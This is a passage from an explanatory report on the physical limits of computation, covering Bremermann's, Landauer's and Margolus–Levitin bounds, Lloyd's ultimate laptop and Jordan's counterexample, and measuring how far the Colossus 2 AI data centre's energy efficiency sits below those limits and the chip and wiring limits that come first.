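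This bound is the best possible for a single change, because a system with half its weight on the ground state and half on a level of energy 2E reaches an orthogonal state in exactly h/4E. It then returns in the same time. Margolus and Levitin found that a system going through a long cycle of different states can take at most 2E/h steps per second, or about 3 × 10³³ per joule, which is half the rate of flipping back and forth.

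The machine holds this energy and need not use it up. Lloyd describes a gate that draws energy from a battery, uses it to perform an operation and then returns it. The number of operations per joule is therefore much larger than Landauer's 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. One joule held in a gate allows up to 6 × 10³³ flips every second for as long as the gate keeps it.

### Splitting the energy among gates

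Running many gates at the same time does not raise the limit, because the energy has to be shared among them. If N gates each hold E/N, each can perform at most 4E/(Nh) operations per second, so together they can perform at most 4E/h, the same as a single gate with all the energy. For example, one gate holding a joule can flip 6 × 10³³ times a second. If a thousand gates share that joule equally, each can flip 6 × 10³⁰ times a second, which gives the same total.

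How the energy is divided among the gates does affect which problems the machine handles well. A few fast gates suit a calculation in which each step depends on the one before, while many slow gates suit work that can be split into independent parts.

Bremermann noted that reading a signal made of energy packets of frequency f dissipates about kT ln 2 as heat at low frequencies but about hf at high ones. At room temperature, hf exceeds kT ln 2 above about 4 × 10¹² cycles per second. He concluded that an efficient computer should use many slow channels rather than a few fast ones, and the finite-time version of Landauer's limit supports the same conclusion.

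### One kilogram in one litre

Lloyd's ultimate laptop is an imaginary machine that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and puts all its mass-energy into logic operations. Its maximum speed follows directly from the theorem:

4mc²/h = 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second

Lloyd's figure is exactly four times Bremermann's, but it is for logic operations, while Bremermann's is for bits passing through channels.

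The theorem uses the energy above the ground state, the lowest state the machine can reach, so counting all of mc² makes a strong assumption about that state. If the machine has to remain a solid object, its lowest state is the same matter at its coldest, and nearly all of mc² is unavailable. To use all of mc², Lloyd's laptop has to be able to turn all its matter into radiation.

The laptop's memory depends on its maximum entropy. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, which equals its maximum entropy divided by k ln 2. Lloyd estimated that maximum by treating the laptop as a litre of light with a total energy of mc². Its temperature would be 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin, and Lloyd compared this state to a thermonuclear explosion. The entropy would be 2.04 × 10⁸ joules per kelvin, which gives a memory of 2.13 × 10³¹ bits. Including other kinds of particles would raise the estimate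 only slowly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would give ten times as many bits.

If the maximum number of operations per second is divided evenly over that memory, each bit can flip about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ times a second. Each bit then flips almost 10¹⁰ times in the third of a nanosecond that light takes to cross ten centimetres. Because signals between the laptop's parts are so slow compared with the flips, it can reach full speed only on work that divides into a huge number of nearly independent pieces.

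### Getting rid of errors

Some of the laptop's operations will go wrong. Correcting an error moves its entropy somewhere else, and if that entropy stays inside the machine, the memory fills with noise. Lloyd assumed that the laptop would radiate it away. A litre cube at 5.87 × 10⁸ kelvin can radiate about 7 × 10⁴⁰ bits per second. At 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, that rate allows roughly one error in every 10¹⁰ operations.

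The glow carries away 4.04 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the total output of the Sun, and the laptop would have to take in the same amount of power to keep running. At that rate it would replace all its mass-energy in less than a nanosecond. Each bit it expelled would cost 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joule, which is Landauer's kT ln 2 at the laptop's own temperature. (Lloyd's paper gives the surface area as 0.01 square metres, but his totals match the 0.06 square metres of a litre cube's six faces.)

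A newer calculation allows fewer errors. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, point out that an operation with a small chance ε of failing adds about ε log₂(1/ε) bits of entropy, because it is also uncertain which operations failed. By this formula, the laptop could make only about one error in 3 × 10¹¹ operations. Lloyd had already concluded that a real machine would have to run more slowly than the theorem allows, because error correction produces heat.

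Lloyd also assumed that somebody could control matter at this temperature, which is far beyond current practice. Quantum computers run cold and at low energies so that their operators can control them. The nearest experiments are collisions between heavy nuclei at Brookhaven National Laboratory. By Lloyd's estimate, each collision has time for about 10⁴ operations on about 10⁴ bits, and the result would be information about nuclear physics rather than the answer to a chosen question.

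### A kilogram of ordinary matter

Lloyd gives a lower figure for a computer that stays solid. A kilogram of ordinary matter has about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei, and small quantum computers already store a bit on a single nucleus. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second, for a total of about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

The theorem gives the same number for a realistic amount of energy. Chemical bonds have energies of about one electronvolt, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joule, for which h/4E is about 10⁻¹⁵ second. One electronvolt for each of 10²⁵ nuclei adds up to 1.6 million joules, less than half a kilowatt-hour. That is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the kilogram's mass-energy, which accounts for nearly all of the difference between 10⁴⁰ and 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

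Even this milder computer could not run at full speed for long. If each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at 300 kelvin, it would release at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts of heat under Landauer's limit, almost two million times the world's energy use. If it erased nothing and made only one error in 10¹⁵ operations, correcting the errors would still release about 1.4 megawatts from a one-kilogram object. Lloyd also considered a machine with 10²³ bits of memory and a connection that carries 10¹² bits per second. Reading its whole memory once would take more than 3,000 years.

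### The Bekenstein bound and the black-hole laptop

The estimate of 2 × 10³¹ bits assumes that the laptop's energy takes the form of light or other known particles. A more general bound on memory came from Jacob Bekenstein's work on black holes. The second law of thermodynamics would fail if matter with too much entropy could fall into a black hole that gained too little entropy in return. To avoid this, Bekenstein conjectured that the entropy of any object has a maximum that depends on its energy E and its radius R:

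S ≤ 2πkRE/(ħc)

The Bekenstein bound, in bits, is about 2.6 × 10⁴³ times the mass in kilograms times the radius in metres. Bekenstein and Schiffer report that physicists have made much progress in supporting it with quantum and statistical arguments that do not involve gravity. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits, almost eleven orders of magnitude more than Lloyd's estimate. It therefore does little to restrict an ordinary computer.

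Bekenstein's bound on memory matters more when the computer shrinks. Lloyd considered compressing the laptop so that signals travel less far and it can do more of its work in sequence. The limiting case is a black hole with a radius of 1.485 × 10⁻²⁷ metres. For that radius, Bekenstein's formula gives 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly the capacity of a one-kilogram black hole. This is about 4,800 terabytes, roughly 10¹⁵ times less than the one-litre laptop can store.

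The maximum speed stays at 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second because the energy has not changed. That energy is spread over fewer bits, so each bit flips more often. A bit flips about once in the time a signal takes to go around the black hole, so the machine is almost completely serial.

Lloyd estimated that the hole would also evaporate in about 10⁻¹⁹ second, long enough for about 10³² operations. The formula in the 2025 paper gives a lifetime of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ second, or nearly 5 × 10³⁴ operations, but a hole that can emit many kinds of particles, as Lloyd assumed, would evaporate sooner.

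Reilly and Lloyd doubt that anyone could program a black hole computer. Over its life, a black hole performs far more operations than the number of bits it can store, and it has to store or expel the entropy of every error. They estimate that the highest tolerable error rate is about (Planck mass ÷ hole's mass)², where the Planck mass is 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ kilogram. For a one-kilogram hole, this is about one error in 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Recovering the answer from the hole's radiation may also require an impractical amount of computation, since black holes appear to scramble information the way encryption does.

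### Speed limits from gravity

Two papers argue that gravity sets a maximum speed of its own, but they count different things.

The idea of combining Bremermann's limit with the speed of light is as old as the limit itself. In 1960, Woodrow Bledsoe pointed out to Bremermann that information must travel from memory to wherever the computer uses it. Bledsoe calculated that, with materials no denser than 20 grams per cubic centimetre, any computer would need at least about 10⁻²⁰ second to fetch data from memory. A machine that had to wait for each item before fetching the next could therefore take at most about 10²⁰ steps per second.

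Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, replaced the limit on density with the condition that the processor must not collapse into a black hole. He considered a processor of mass M and width L that performs operations one at a time. Each operation takes at least h/Mc², by Bremermann's argument, and at least L/c, the time light needs to cross the processor. To avoid collapse, L must be greater than GM/c², where G is the gravitational constant.

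Adding mass shortens the first of these times but lengthens the second. The best compromise is a mass of about 55 micrograms, at which both times equal √(Gh/c⁵), or about 10⁻⁴³ second. Gorelik's maximum is therefore about 10⁴³ bits per second for any mass. He presented this as a correction to Bremermann's limit and traced Lloyd's figure of about 10⁵⁰ to the uncorrected version.

However, Lloyd's figure is the total for all the bits in the machine. Each bit in the litre version flips about 10¹⁹ times a second, and each bit in the black-hole version about 10³⁴ times, both far below 10⁴³. Gorelik's result limits the speed of a single chain of steps, and many chains can run in parallel.

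Hsu's *Physical limits on information processing* derives a limit on a device's total operations per second by combining the Margolus–Levitin theorem with the hoop conjecture, which holds that an object collapses into a black hole if too much energy is packed into too small a space. The most energy a device can hold without collapsing is proportional to its width, so its maximum number of operations per second is also proportional to its width. If the width doubles, the volume grows by a factor of eight, but the maximum speed only doubles.

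Hsu ignored factors close to one, so his formula gives only rough numbers. For a litre, it allows about 10⁷⁷ operations per second, which would require packing several times the Earth's mass into that litre. The cap is irrelevant to any machine people could build from ordinary materials, and it rises with size, unlike Gorelik's single absolute rate.

| Source | What the figure counts | Applies to | Maximum per second |
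|---|---|---|---|
| Bremermann | Bits passing through all channels | One kilogram | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Lloyd | Operations by all gates | One kilogram, all of it turned into energy | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ |
| Lloyd | Operations by all gates | One kilogram of ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ |
| Gorelik | Steps in a single chain | Any mass | about 10⁴³ |
| Hsu | Operations by all components | One litre, any mass short of collapse | about 10⁷⁷ |

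### Jordan's counterexample

Lloyd treats the time a system takes to reach an orthogonal state as the time it takes to perform an operation. The two times are the same for a bit that flips from 0 to 1. *On the Interpretation of Energy as the Rate of Quantum Computation* goes further and suggests identifying a system's energy with the rate at which it computes, provided that a suitable definition of the amount of computing can be found.

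Jordan (2017), in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*, showed that the two times can differ in a quantum computer. His design performs G logic gates while passing through only about three orthogonal states, however large G is. He gives the theorem's bound as h/2E, twice the original value, but this does not affect his argument.

Jordan's construction adds a clock, a row of extra qubits (quantum bits) that marks how many gates the machine has completed. The clock would normally be at one position at a time, but Jordan starts it in a superposition, a quantum combination of many positions at once, spread over a range about as wide as the whole calculation. The spread then moves along the row like a wave. After a few more gates, it still overlaps almost completely with its earlier position, so the new state is not orthogonal to the old one. The theorem limits how soon the wave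 can move clear of its starting position, but by then the machine has performed about G gates.

Because the wave is wide, parts of it would begin with some gates already done and finish with others still to do. Jordan solved this by adding gates that do nothing before and after the real ones. In his worked example, with 2G such gates on each side, a measurement at the end finds the finished answer at least 88% of the time.

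For forces of fixed strength between the qubits, the energy falls as 1/G² and the speed falls as 1/G, so the number of gates per second per joule grows in proportion to G, without limit. A second version keeps the speed constant while the spread of the energy falls as 1/G. The time of each gate is very uncertain, but the uncertainties are correlated, so the gates still happen in the right order.

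This disproves the claim that energy alone limits how fast a quantum computer can run. In Jordan's designs, the speed per joule can grow without limit, but the speed itself can do so only with stronger and stronger forces between the qubits. Jordan left open whether any design could avoid this and whether such low-energy machines could correct their errors. With forces of ordinary strength, his design runs one gate after another at a modest speed, far below Lloyd's figure for a kilogram, and its simplest form needs about one extra qubit for each gate.

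Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of Jordan's paper. The 2017 review *Quantum speed limits* repeats his conclusion that a realistic bound needs extra assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast it can transmit it. Reilly and Lloyd restated the energy limit on operations in 2025 without discussing Jordan's paper.

*Computing with a single qubit faster than the computation quantum speed limit* (Sinitsyn, 2017) accepts the older theorem about the spread of energy but gives an example in which one qubit solves a problem faster than that theorem allows for classical hardware. The qubit uses nonorthogonal states, so the number of logic operations no longer determines the minimum time.

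Both results depend on quantum states that ordinary chips don't use. But Jordan notes that every logic gate in a classical computer takes the machine to an orthogonal state, so the theorem still limits the hardware that runs today's AI systems.

He suggests different limits for quantum machines. Two neighbouring qubits cannot interact faster than a signal can travel between them, and the spacing of atoms may limit how close together they can be. If the spacing is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metre, light takes about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ second to cross it, which allows about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ interactions per second. A kilogram with 10²⁵ nuclei could then perform about 10⁴³ operations per second. This rough ceiling is about a thousand times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter, and it would hold even if energy set no limit.

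## Measuring how far a present AI data centre is from the limits

Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, can be compared with the physical limits because SpaceX disclosed the number of chips there and their power draw in a filing for investors. The early November 2026 ranking that put New Carlisle first listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts of IT power. A later update from Epoch AI raises that to 1,246 megawatts, making it the largest operating AI data centre by power as well as by computing capacity.

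Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.475 million H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA AI chip that can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, so the site can do about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

### What a joule buys at Colossus 2

The number of FLOPs per joule depends on which equipment's energy is counted. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists two kinds of NVIDIA chip at the site, the B200 and the newer B300. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 B300s at 720 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, or 10¹⁶ per chip. This rating assumes sparsity, meaning that half of certain numbers in the calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* halves such figures because, as far as Epoch AI knows, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity. That leaves 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

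The B300 itself draws up to 1,400 watts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Its server also contains other processors, memory and networking equipment, and SpaceX's filing lists 220 megawatts for 110,000 of these chips, or 2,000 watts each. Epoch AI adds 14% for the remaining IT equipment. Cooling and other overheads then add 20% at peak for the biggest cloud companies and 40% for most other operators. The table uses 40%.

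| Power counted | Watts per B300 | 8-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | 1,400 | 3.6 × 10¹² |
| Its share of the server | 2,000 | 2.5 × 10¹² |
| Its share of all IT equipment | 2,280 | 2.2 × 10¹² |
| Its share of the whole facility | 3,190 | 1.6 × 10¹² |

A common error is to estimate a data centre's efficiency by dividing a chip's speed by the chip's own power. Here that overstates the site's efficiency by a factor of 2.3.

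Epoch AI's estimated totals for Colossus 2 nearly match the chip-by-chip calculation. Dividing 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s by 1,246 megawatts gives 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule of IT power, or 1.7 × 10¹² with 40% overhead. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's older Trainium2 chips, performs fewer operations per joule. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates 1.62 × 10²¹ operations per second from 1,037 megawatts, or 1.6 × 10¹² per joule. Epoch AI expects its power figure for a site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. This uncertainty is small compared with the gaps described below, which run to factors of thousands or millions.

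NVIDIA lists its newest chip, Rubin, at 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, and a rack of 72 at 1.26 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. NVIDIA's technical documentation gives the rack's maximum power as 227 kilowatts. That works out to 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, a little over twice the figure for a B300 server. With the same overheads as before, a facility full of Rubin racks would do about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule.

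Numerical precision matters as much as the choice of chip. The next table counts only each chip's own power and leaves out sparsity. For the H100, it uses the 700 watts and the 16-bit speed given by Ho and colleagues. For Rubin, it uses 2,300 watts, which Tom's Hardware reported after NVIDIA reportedly raised the chip's power by 500 watts.

| Chip | 16-bit FLOP per joule | 8-bit FLOP per joule | 4-bit FLOP per joule |
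|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.8 × 10¹² | not listed |
| B300 | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3.6 × 10¹² | 1.1 × 10¹³ |
| Rubin | 1.7 × 10¹² | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1.5 × 10¹³ |

The Rubin chip is almost nine times as efficient with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. At 16 bits it is no more efficient than the B300.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

All these figures are for peak speed, which a chip reaches only if its arithmetic circuits always have the next numbers ready. The circuits often wait for data from memory or other chips. Large sites are also sometimes idle or under maintenance, and Epoch AI puts their average power consumption at 60–80% of capacity.

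When a data centre runs below its peak, its computing speed can fall by more than its power use, which lowers its efficiency. If Colossus 2 did 40% of its peak FLOPs over a month while using 70% of its maximum energy, it would achieve about 1.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule of IT energy instead of 2.3 × 10¹². Nobody outside the companies knows the real percentages. *MLPerf Power* (2024) sets out a standard way to measure energy efficiency on machines running real AI workloads, from tiny sensors to data-centre clusters. Its benchmarks cover whole systems because efficiency depends on the workload and on how the parts of the system interact.

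NVIDIA's example of a Rubin data centre combines the chips' peak speed with less than their peak power. The company lists 40,000 chips and 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers for a 100-megawatt site, or 7 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. But 40,000 chips in racks that each drew 227 kilowatts would need about 126 megawatts. The plan relies on software that shifts power between racks, since many racks draw less than their maximum at any moment. If reaching the listed speed took the full 227 kilowatts per rack, the chips could not all reach it at once.

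Peak FLOPs can also understate progress. NVIDIA claims that a Rubin rack running a particular language model produces up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that such models read and write) per megawatt as the B200 rack. Peak 8-bit FLOP per joule only about doubled between the two racks. If the claim is right, most of the gain came from other sources, such as faster memory, numbers with fewer bits and better software. The physical limits in the rest of this section apply to the hardware, so peak speed is the right measure to compare with them. The gap between one machine's peak speed and another's achieved speed should not be treated as a difference between the machines.

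### Landauer's limit in FLOPs

At 300 kelvin, 1,246 megawatts can erase at most 4.3 × 10²⁹ bits per second. Colossus 2 does 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. These figures differ by eight orders of magnitude, but that isn't the data centre's distance from the limit, because one counts bits erased and the other counts floating-point operations.

Forethought estimated that each FLOP erases ten bits. A FLOP takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one, so it loses eight bits, and Forethought added a little for intermediate steps. This gave a ceiling of 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above its estimate of about 10¹³ FLOP per joule for the chips of February 2025.

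Under the same assumption, Colossus 2 could do at most 4.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP/s on its present power, which is 15 million times its actual peak, or 7.2 orders of magnitude more. Rubin racks, at 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, would be a factor of 6.3 million, or 6.8 orders of magnitude, below the ceiling.

The gap looks wider in late 2026 than it did to Forethought in early 2025, although chips have improved, because Forethought's starting point of 10¹³ FLOP per joule was high for 8-bit numbers. The H100 did 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP per joule even counting only the chip's own power, and the B300 needs 4-bit numbers to reach 10¹³. Forethought called its figures rough, and the difference is less than one order of magnitude.

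Temperature matters even less. NVIDIA designed the Rubin rack for coolant that enters at 45 °C, and at that temperature the minimum heat per erased bit is only 6% higher than at 300 kelvin.

### Counting the erasures in a multiplier

The size of the gap depends far more on the assumption of ten erasures per FLOP than on any choice of chip. That figure covers a multiplication's inputs and output but almost none of the intermediate steps.

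A simple multiplier circuit works much like long multiplication on paper. An AND gate multiplies one bit of the first number by one bit of the second, and adders then sum the results column by column. Ho and colleagues describe a circuit for 4-bit whole numbers that has 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders. A half adder sums two bits and a full adder sums three, including one carried over from the previous column. One can build a half adder from two simple gates and a full adder from five. The whole circuit then has

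16 + (8 × 5) + (4 × 2) = 64 gates

The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates, 48 full adders and 8 half adders, which makes 320 gates.

In an ordinary chip, each gate stores its output as electric charge on a wire until the next calculation overwrites it. The chip keeps no record of the old value, so each gate can erase up to one bit per calculation. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), a paper on designing algorithms that erase fewer bits, also uses up to one bit per gate. At that rate, an 8-bit multiplication erases up to about 320 bits, 32 times Forethought's figure.

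The count of 320 is rough, and the real number could be a few times higher or lower, though hardly as low as ten. An 8-bit floating-point number uses some of its bits for the exponent, which sets where the point goes, so the circuit has fewer digits to multiply. But it needs extra gates to add the exponents and round the result. Gates whose output stays the same from one calculation to the next also release little heat.

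A real chip has much more in it than multipliers. Ho and colleagues worked out how many transistors the H100 has for each 16-bit FLOP it does in one tick of its clock. It has 80 billion transistors, ticks 1.83 billion times a second and does 989.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s:

(80 × 10⁹ × 1.83 × 10⁹) ÷ (989.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 148,000 transistors per FLOP

The chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the figure for them is about 74,000. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in each tick, which leaves about 7,400 switches. Counting each switch as an erased bit overstates the number of erased bits, since a single gate contains several transistors. The table shows how the ceiling falls as the number of erased bits rises.

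| What counts as an erasure | Erasures per 8-bit FLOP | Ceiling (FLOP per joule) | Room above Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumption | 10 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 15 million-fold (7.2 orders of magnitude) |
| Every gate in an 8-bit multiplier | 320 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 460,000-fold (5.7) |
| Transistors that switch in an H100 | 7,400 | 4.7 × 10¹⁶ | 20,000-fold (4.3) |
| Every transistor in an H100 | 74,000 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2,000-fold (3.3) |

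The values in the top and bottom rows of the table differ by almost four orders of magnitude, although all four rows use the same physics and the same data centre.

The rows based on the H100 reflect a chip design that can be changed. Many of the H100's transistors store data, direct its movement or do other kinds of arithmetic, and Ho and colleagues guessed that at least a third of the chip's circuitry serves 16-bit calculations. This overhead may already be falling. Hashrate Index, a trade publication, gives Rubin 336 billion transistors, 4.2 times as many as the H100. Rubin does 8.8 times as many 8-bit FLOPs per second, so at the same clock speed it would have about half as many transistors per FLOP.

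The row for 320 erasures is the better ceiling for a chip made of ordinary gates, because the chip multiplies using gates that each erase their previous output. A multiplier made of irreversible gates could not get down to the ten erasures that Forethought presented as a ballpark for the limits of non-reversible computing. To get that low, it would have to undo its intermediate steps instead of overwriting them, which is reversible computing on a small scale.

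For a machine that can undo its intermediate steps, however, ten erasures per FLOP is not a minimum either. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the kind of calculation that makes up most of the work in an AI model, takes about two billion FLOPs. The inputs are two million 8-bit numbers, or 16 million bits, so even a machine that erased all of them at the end would erase only 0.008 bits per FLOP. It would normally erase less, because an AI model reuses its parameters and so keeps at least one of the tables. Ten erasures per FLOP is therefore a compromise between a machine that overwrites everything and one that overwrites only its inputs, and it describes neither well.

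The ceiling is lower still if the gates must be reliable. An error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires about 50 times Landauer's minimum energy per operation, according to Bennett's formula. If each of the 320 gates had to dissipate that much, the ceiling would be 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per joule, about 9,300 times Colossus 2's present efficiency. Ho and colleagues likewise allowed one to two extra orders of magnitude of energy for storing a bit reliably. AI models can work with some imprecision in their arithmetic, so their designers might accept a higher error rate, but a ceiling that assumes perfectly reliable gates at Landauer's minimum is too high.

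### Bremermann's limit for ten thousand tonnes

Applying Bremermann's limit to a data centre requires a figure for its mass. An assumed 10⁷ kilograms, or 10,000 tonnes, is close to the estimated weight of the computer racks at Colossus 2. At 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the site's capacity corresponds to about 584,000 chips, which would fill about 8,100 racks. RDP, a hardware vendor, gives a weight of about 1.36 tonnes for a B300 rack, so the racks would weigh about 11,000 tonnes in total.

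At 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram, 10⁷ kilograms could process at most 1.36 × 10⁵⁷ bits per second. If each FLOP counts as ten bits, Colossus 2 processes about 2.9 × 10²² bits per second. The limit is almost 5 × 10³⁴ times higher, a gap of about 35 orders of magnitude.

That number is no use to an engineer, because it compares the site with a machine that computes with all the energy in its own mass, which for 10⁷ kilograms is 9 × 10²³ joules. Colossus 2 would have to run at full power for 23 million years to draw that much energy from its power supply. The number also changes with mass that does no computing. If SpaceXAI replaced the steel frames of its racks with something lighter, the site would move closer to Bremermann's limit without computing any faster. Counting the mass of the buildings and the gas turbines that power the site would move it further away.

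Lloyd's ceiling for ordinary solid matter, about 10⁴⁰ operations per second per kilogram, is somewhat more realistic and allows 10⁴⁷ operations per second for the same racks. If each FLOP counts as 320 gate operations, Colossus 2 does about 9 × 10²³ operations per second, 23 orders of magnitude below that ceiling. With the site's electricity, Landauer's limit allows 4.3 × 10²⁹ erasures per second, which is more than 17 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's ceiling, so heat is still the tighter constraint.

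### How long the gap would last

The gaps are easier to grasp as lengths of time. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the FLOPs per joule of leading AI chips had doubled about every two years. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, which includes data from 2026, still gives roughly 40% a year. If that rate continued, the time needed to close a gap would be

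years = log(gap) ÷ log(1.4)

At Forethought's ten erasures per FLOP, the trend would take 49 years to close the 15-million-fold gap to the ceiling. It would reach the ceiling in 39 years at 320 erasures per FLOP, in 29 years if each of the 7,400 transistors that switch per FLOP in an H100 erased a bit, and in 23 years if all of the chip's transistors did.

These figures assume that efficiency keeps doubling at the same rate, which may well not happen. Ho and colleagues' limit for present transistor technology is far below all but the lowest of these ceilings, so the trend could not continue for decades without a different kind of chip. They also cite a doubling time for computers in general of 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000, and 2.7 years after that. If efficiency doubled only every 2.7 years, the 15-million-fold gap would take 64 years to close.

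The figures for individual chips give a further reason for doubt. Epoch AI measured its 2024 trend with 16-bit numbers. Counting only the chip's own power, Rubin does about 2.7 times as many 8-bit FLOPs per joule as the H100 but only 1.2 times as many 16-bit ones. Designers may have given more of the chip to short numbers because AI developers now use them, so the 16-bit figure may understate progress in the underlying technology. But moving to shorter numbers also raises the ceiling on FLOPs per joule, because a 4-bit multiplier has 64 gates where an 8-bit one has 320. Only gains at a fixed precision bring a chip nearer to Landauer's limit, and numbers cannot get shorter than one bit.

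Earlier forecasts of this kind have been fragile. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* predicted in 2016 that gains in energy efficiency would reach Landauer's limit within 15 to 60 years. Its pessimistic case considered a four-processor computer that did 1.2 × 10¹² computations per second on 620 watts, and assumed that each computation made all 4.3 billion transistors discard a bit. On that assumption, the computer was only three orders of magnitude from the limit, a gap that would close in less than 18 years if efficiency doubled every 1.57 years.

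The paper's own numbers give a much smaller gap. The computer would erase 3.2 × 10²⁵ bits per kilowatt-hour, and Landauer's limit allows about 1.25 × 10²⁷, which is about 40 times as many. But the assumed number of erasures is too pessimistic, because the computer did hundreds of computations per clock tick and the same transistors could not have erased a new bit for each one. Correcting the first problem narrows the gap and correcting the second widens it, so a date based on an assumed number of erasures deserves little confidence.

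Colossus 2 has grown without getting closer to the limit. Between the summer and late 2026, its IT power rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts and its peak speed from 2.2 × 10²¹ to 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, while its efficiency stayed at 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. The industry's record computing capacity has also grown mainly through greater power use. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplied by the 40% annual gain in efficiency, this gives a factor of 3.2 a year, almost exactly the growth in record computing capacity that Epoch AI measured separately. Power accounts for about 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

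## Finding the chip and wiring limits that come first

A chip runs into engineering limits long before it reaches Landauer's limit. Mamaluy, Udoy and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* that one of the best current transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules (1 attojoule is 10⁻¹⁸ joules) to switch, at least 10,000 times Landauer's minimum for erasing a bit.

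The computer scientist Igor Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, argued that this is the usual pattern. He reviewed the known limits and found most of those from basic physics too loose to affect practical computers. For example, Lloyd had estimated that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could last another 150 years, and the physicist Lawrence Krauss had estimated 600. The chip industry's own roadmap projected 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons.

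### Charging a transistor and its wire

A transistor is a switch that a voltage opens and closes. The voltage acts on a part of the transistor called the gate. The chip turns the transistor on by putting charge on the gate and off by draining it. The energy this takes depends on the voltage V and the capacitance C, which is the amount of charge the gate holds per volt. Charging the gate stores ½CV² and wastes the same amount as heat in the circuit that delivers the charge. Draining the gate turns the stored half into heat too. Each change of state therefore releases ½CV², and switching on and off again releases CV². (A chip that charged its gates slowly could recover some of this energy, which is one route to reversible computing.)

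Mamaluy and colleagues estimate the capacitance of a gate at about 64 × 10⁻¹⁸ farad. At 0.7 volt, this gives a CV² of 31 attojoules, the low end of their range. The high end allows for stray capacitance around the transistor.

The transistor also has to charge the wire that carries its output. According to Ho and colleagues, wires on a chip have a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre (a picofarad is 10⁻¹² farad). They infer from the H100's power use that each switching transistor charges about 240 nanometres of wire, which takes three quarters as much energy as charging the gate. Charging a wire one millimetre long takes about 3,000 times as much energy as charging the gate.

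Smaller transistors have less capacitance, so the energy per switch can fall with each generation of chips even at the same voltage. A wire's capacitance per centimetre depends on its proportions rather than its size, so it doesn't fall as wires shrink. Industry reports from 2007 to 2022 consistently give about 2 picofarads per centimetre. Better insulation between the wires could cut that by a factor of four at most, and thinner wires have more resistance, which slows the signal. Markov estimated that 30–60% of a conventional chip's energy went into wires and the gates that boost signals along them.

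### Why the voltage stopped falling

Lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, because the energy a transistor uses to switch falls with the square of the voltage. For decades, engineers lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistors, which kept the heat per square centimetre constant while the number of transistors grew. This pattern, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, when Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because its heat would have required awkward cooling.

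The voltage stopped falling because a transistor never switches off completely. Electrons have a range of thermal energies, and a few always have enough to cross the barrier that blocks the current. At 300 kelvin, raising the barrier by 60 millivolts reduces this leakage tenfold. An ordinary transistor cannot do better, because 60 millivolts is (kT/e) ln 10, where e is the charge of an electron. Lowering a transistor's turn-on voltage by 60 millivolts, so that the chip can use a lower supply voltage, therefore increases the leakage tenfold.

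Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that practical chips need at least 0.5 volt, with 0.2 to control leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current. Present chips use about 0.7 volt. The theoretical minimum is 36 millivolts, but a transistor at that voltage carries only four times as much current when on as when off, which is too small a difference for practical logic.

Studies of multiplier circuits found that they used the least energy at around 0.2 volt. Below that, each calculation takes so long that the extra leakage outweighs the saving from the lower voltage. Running at 0.2 volt instead of 0.7 would cut switching energy by a factor of 12, but the chip would be much slower, so the operator would need more chips to do the same work.

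### Leakage and heat

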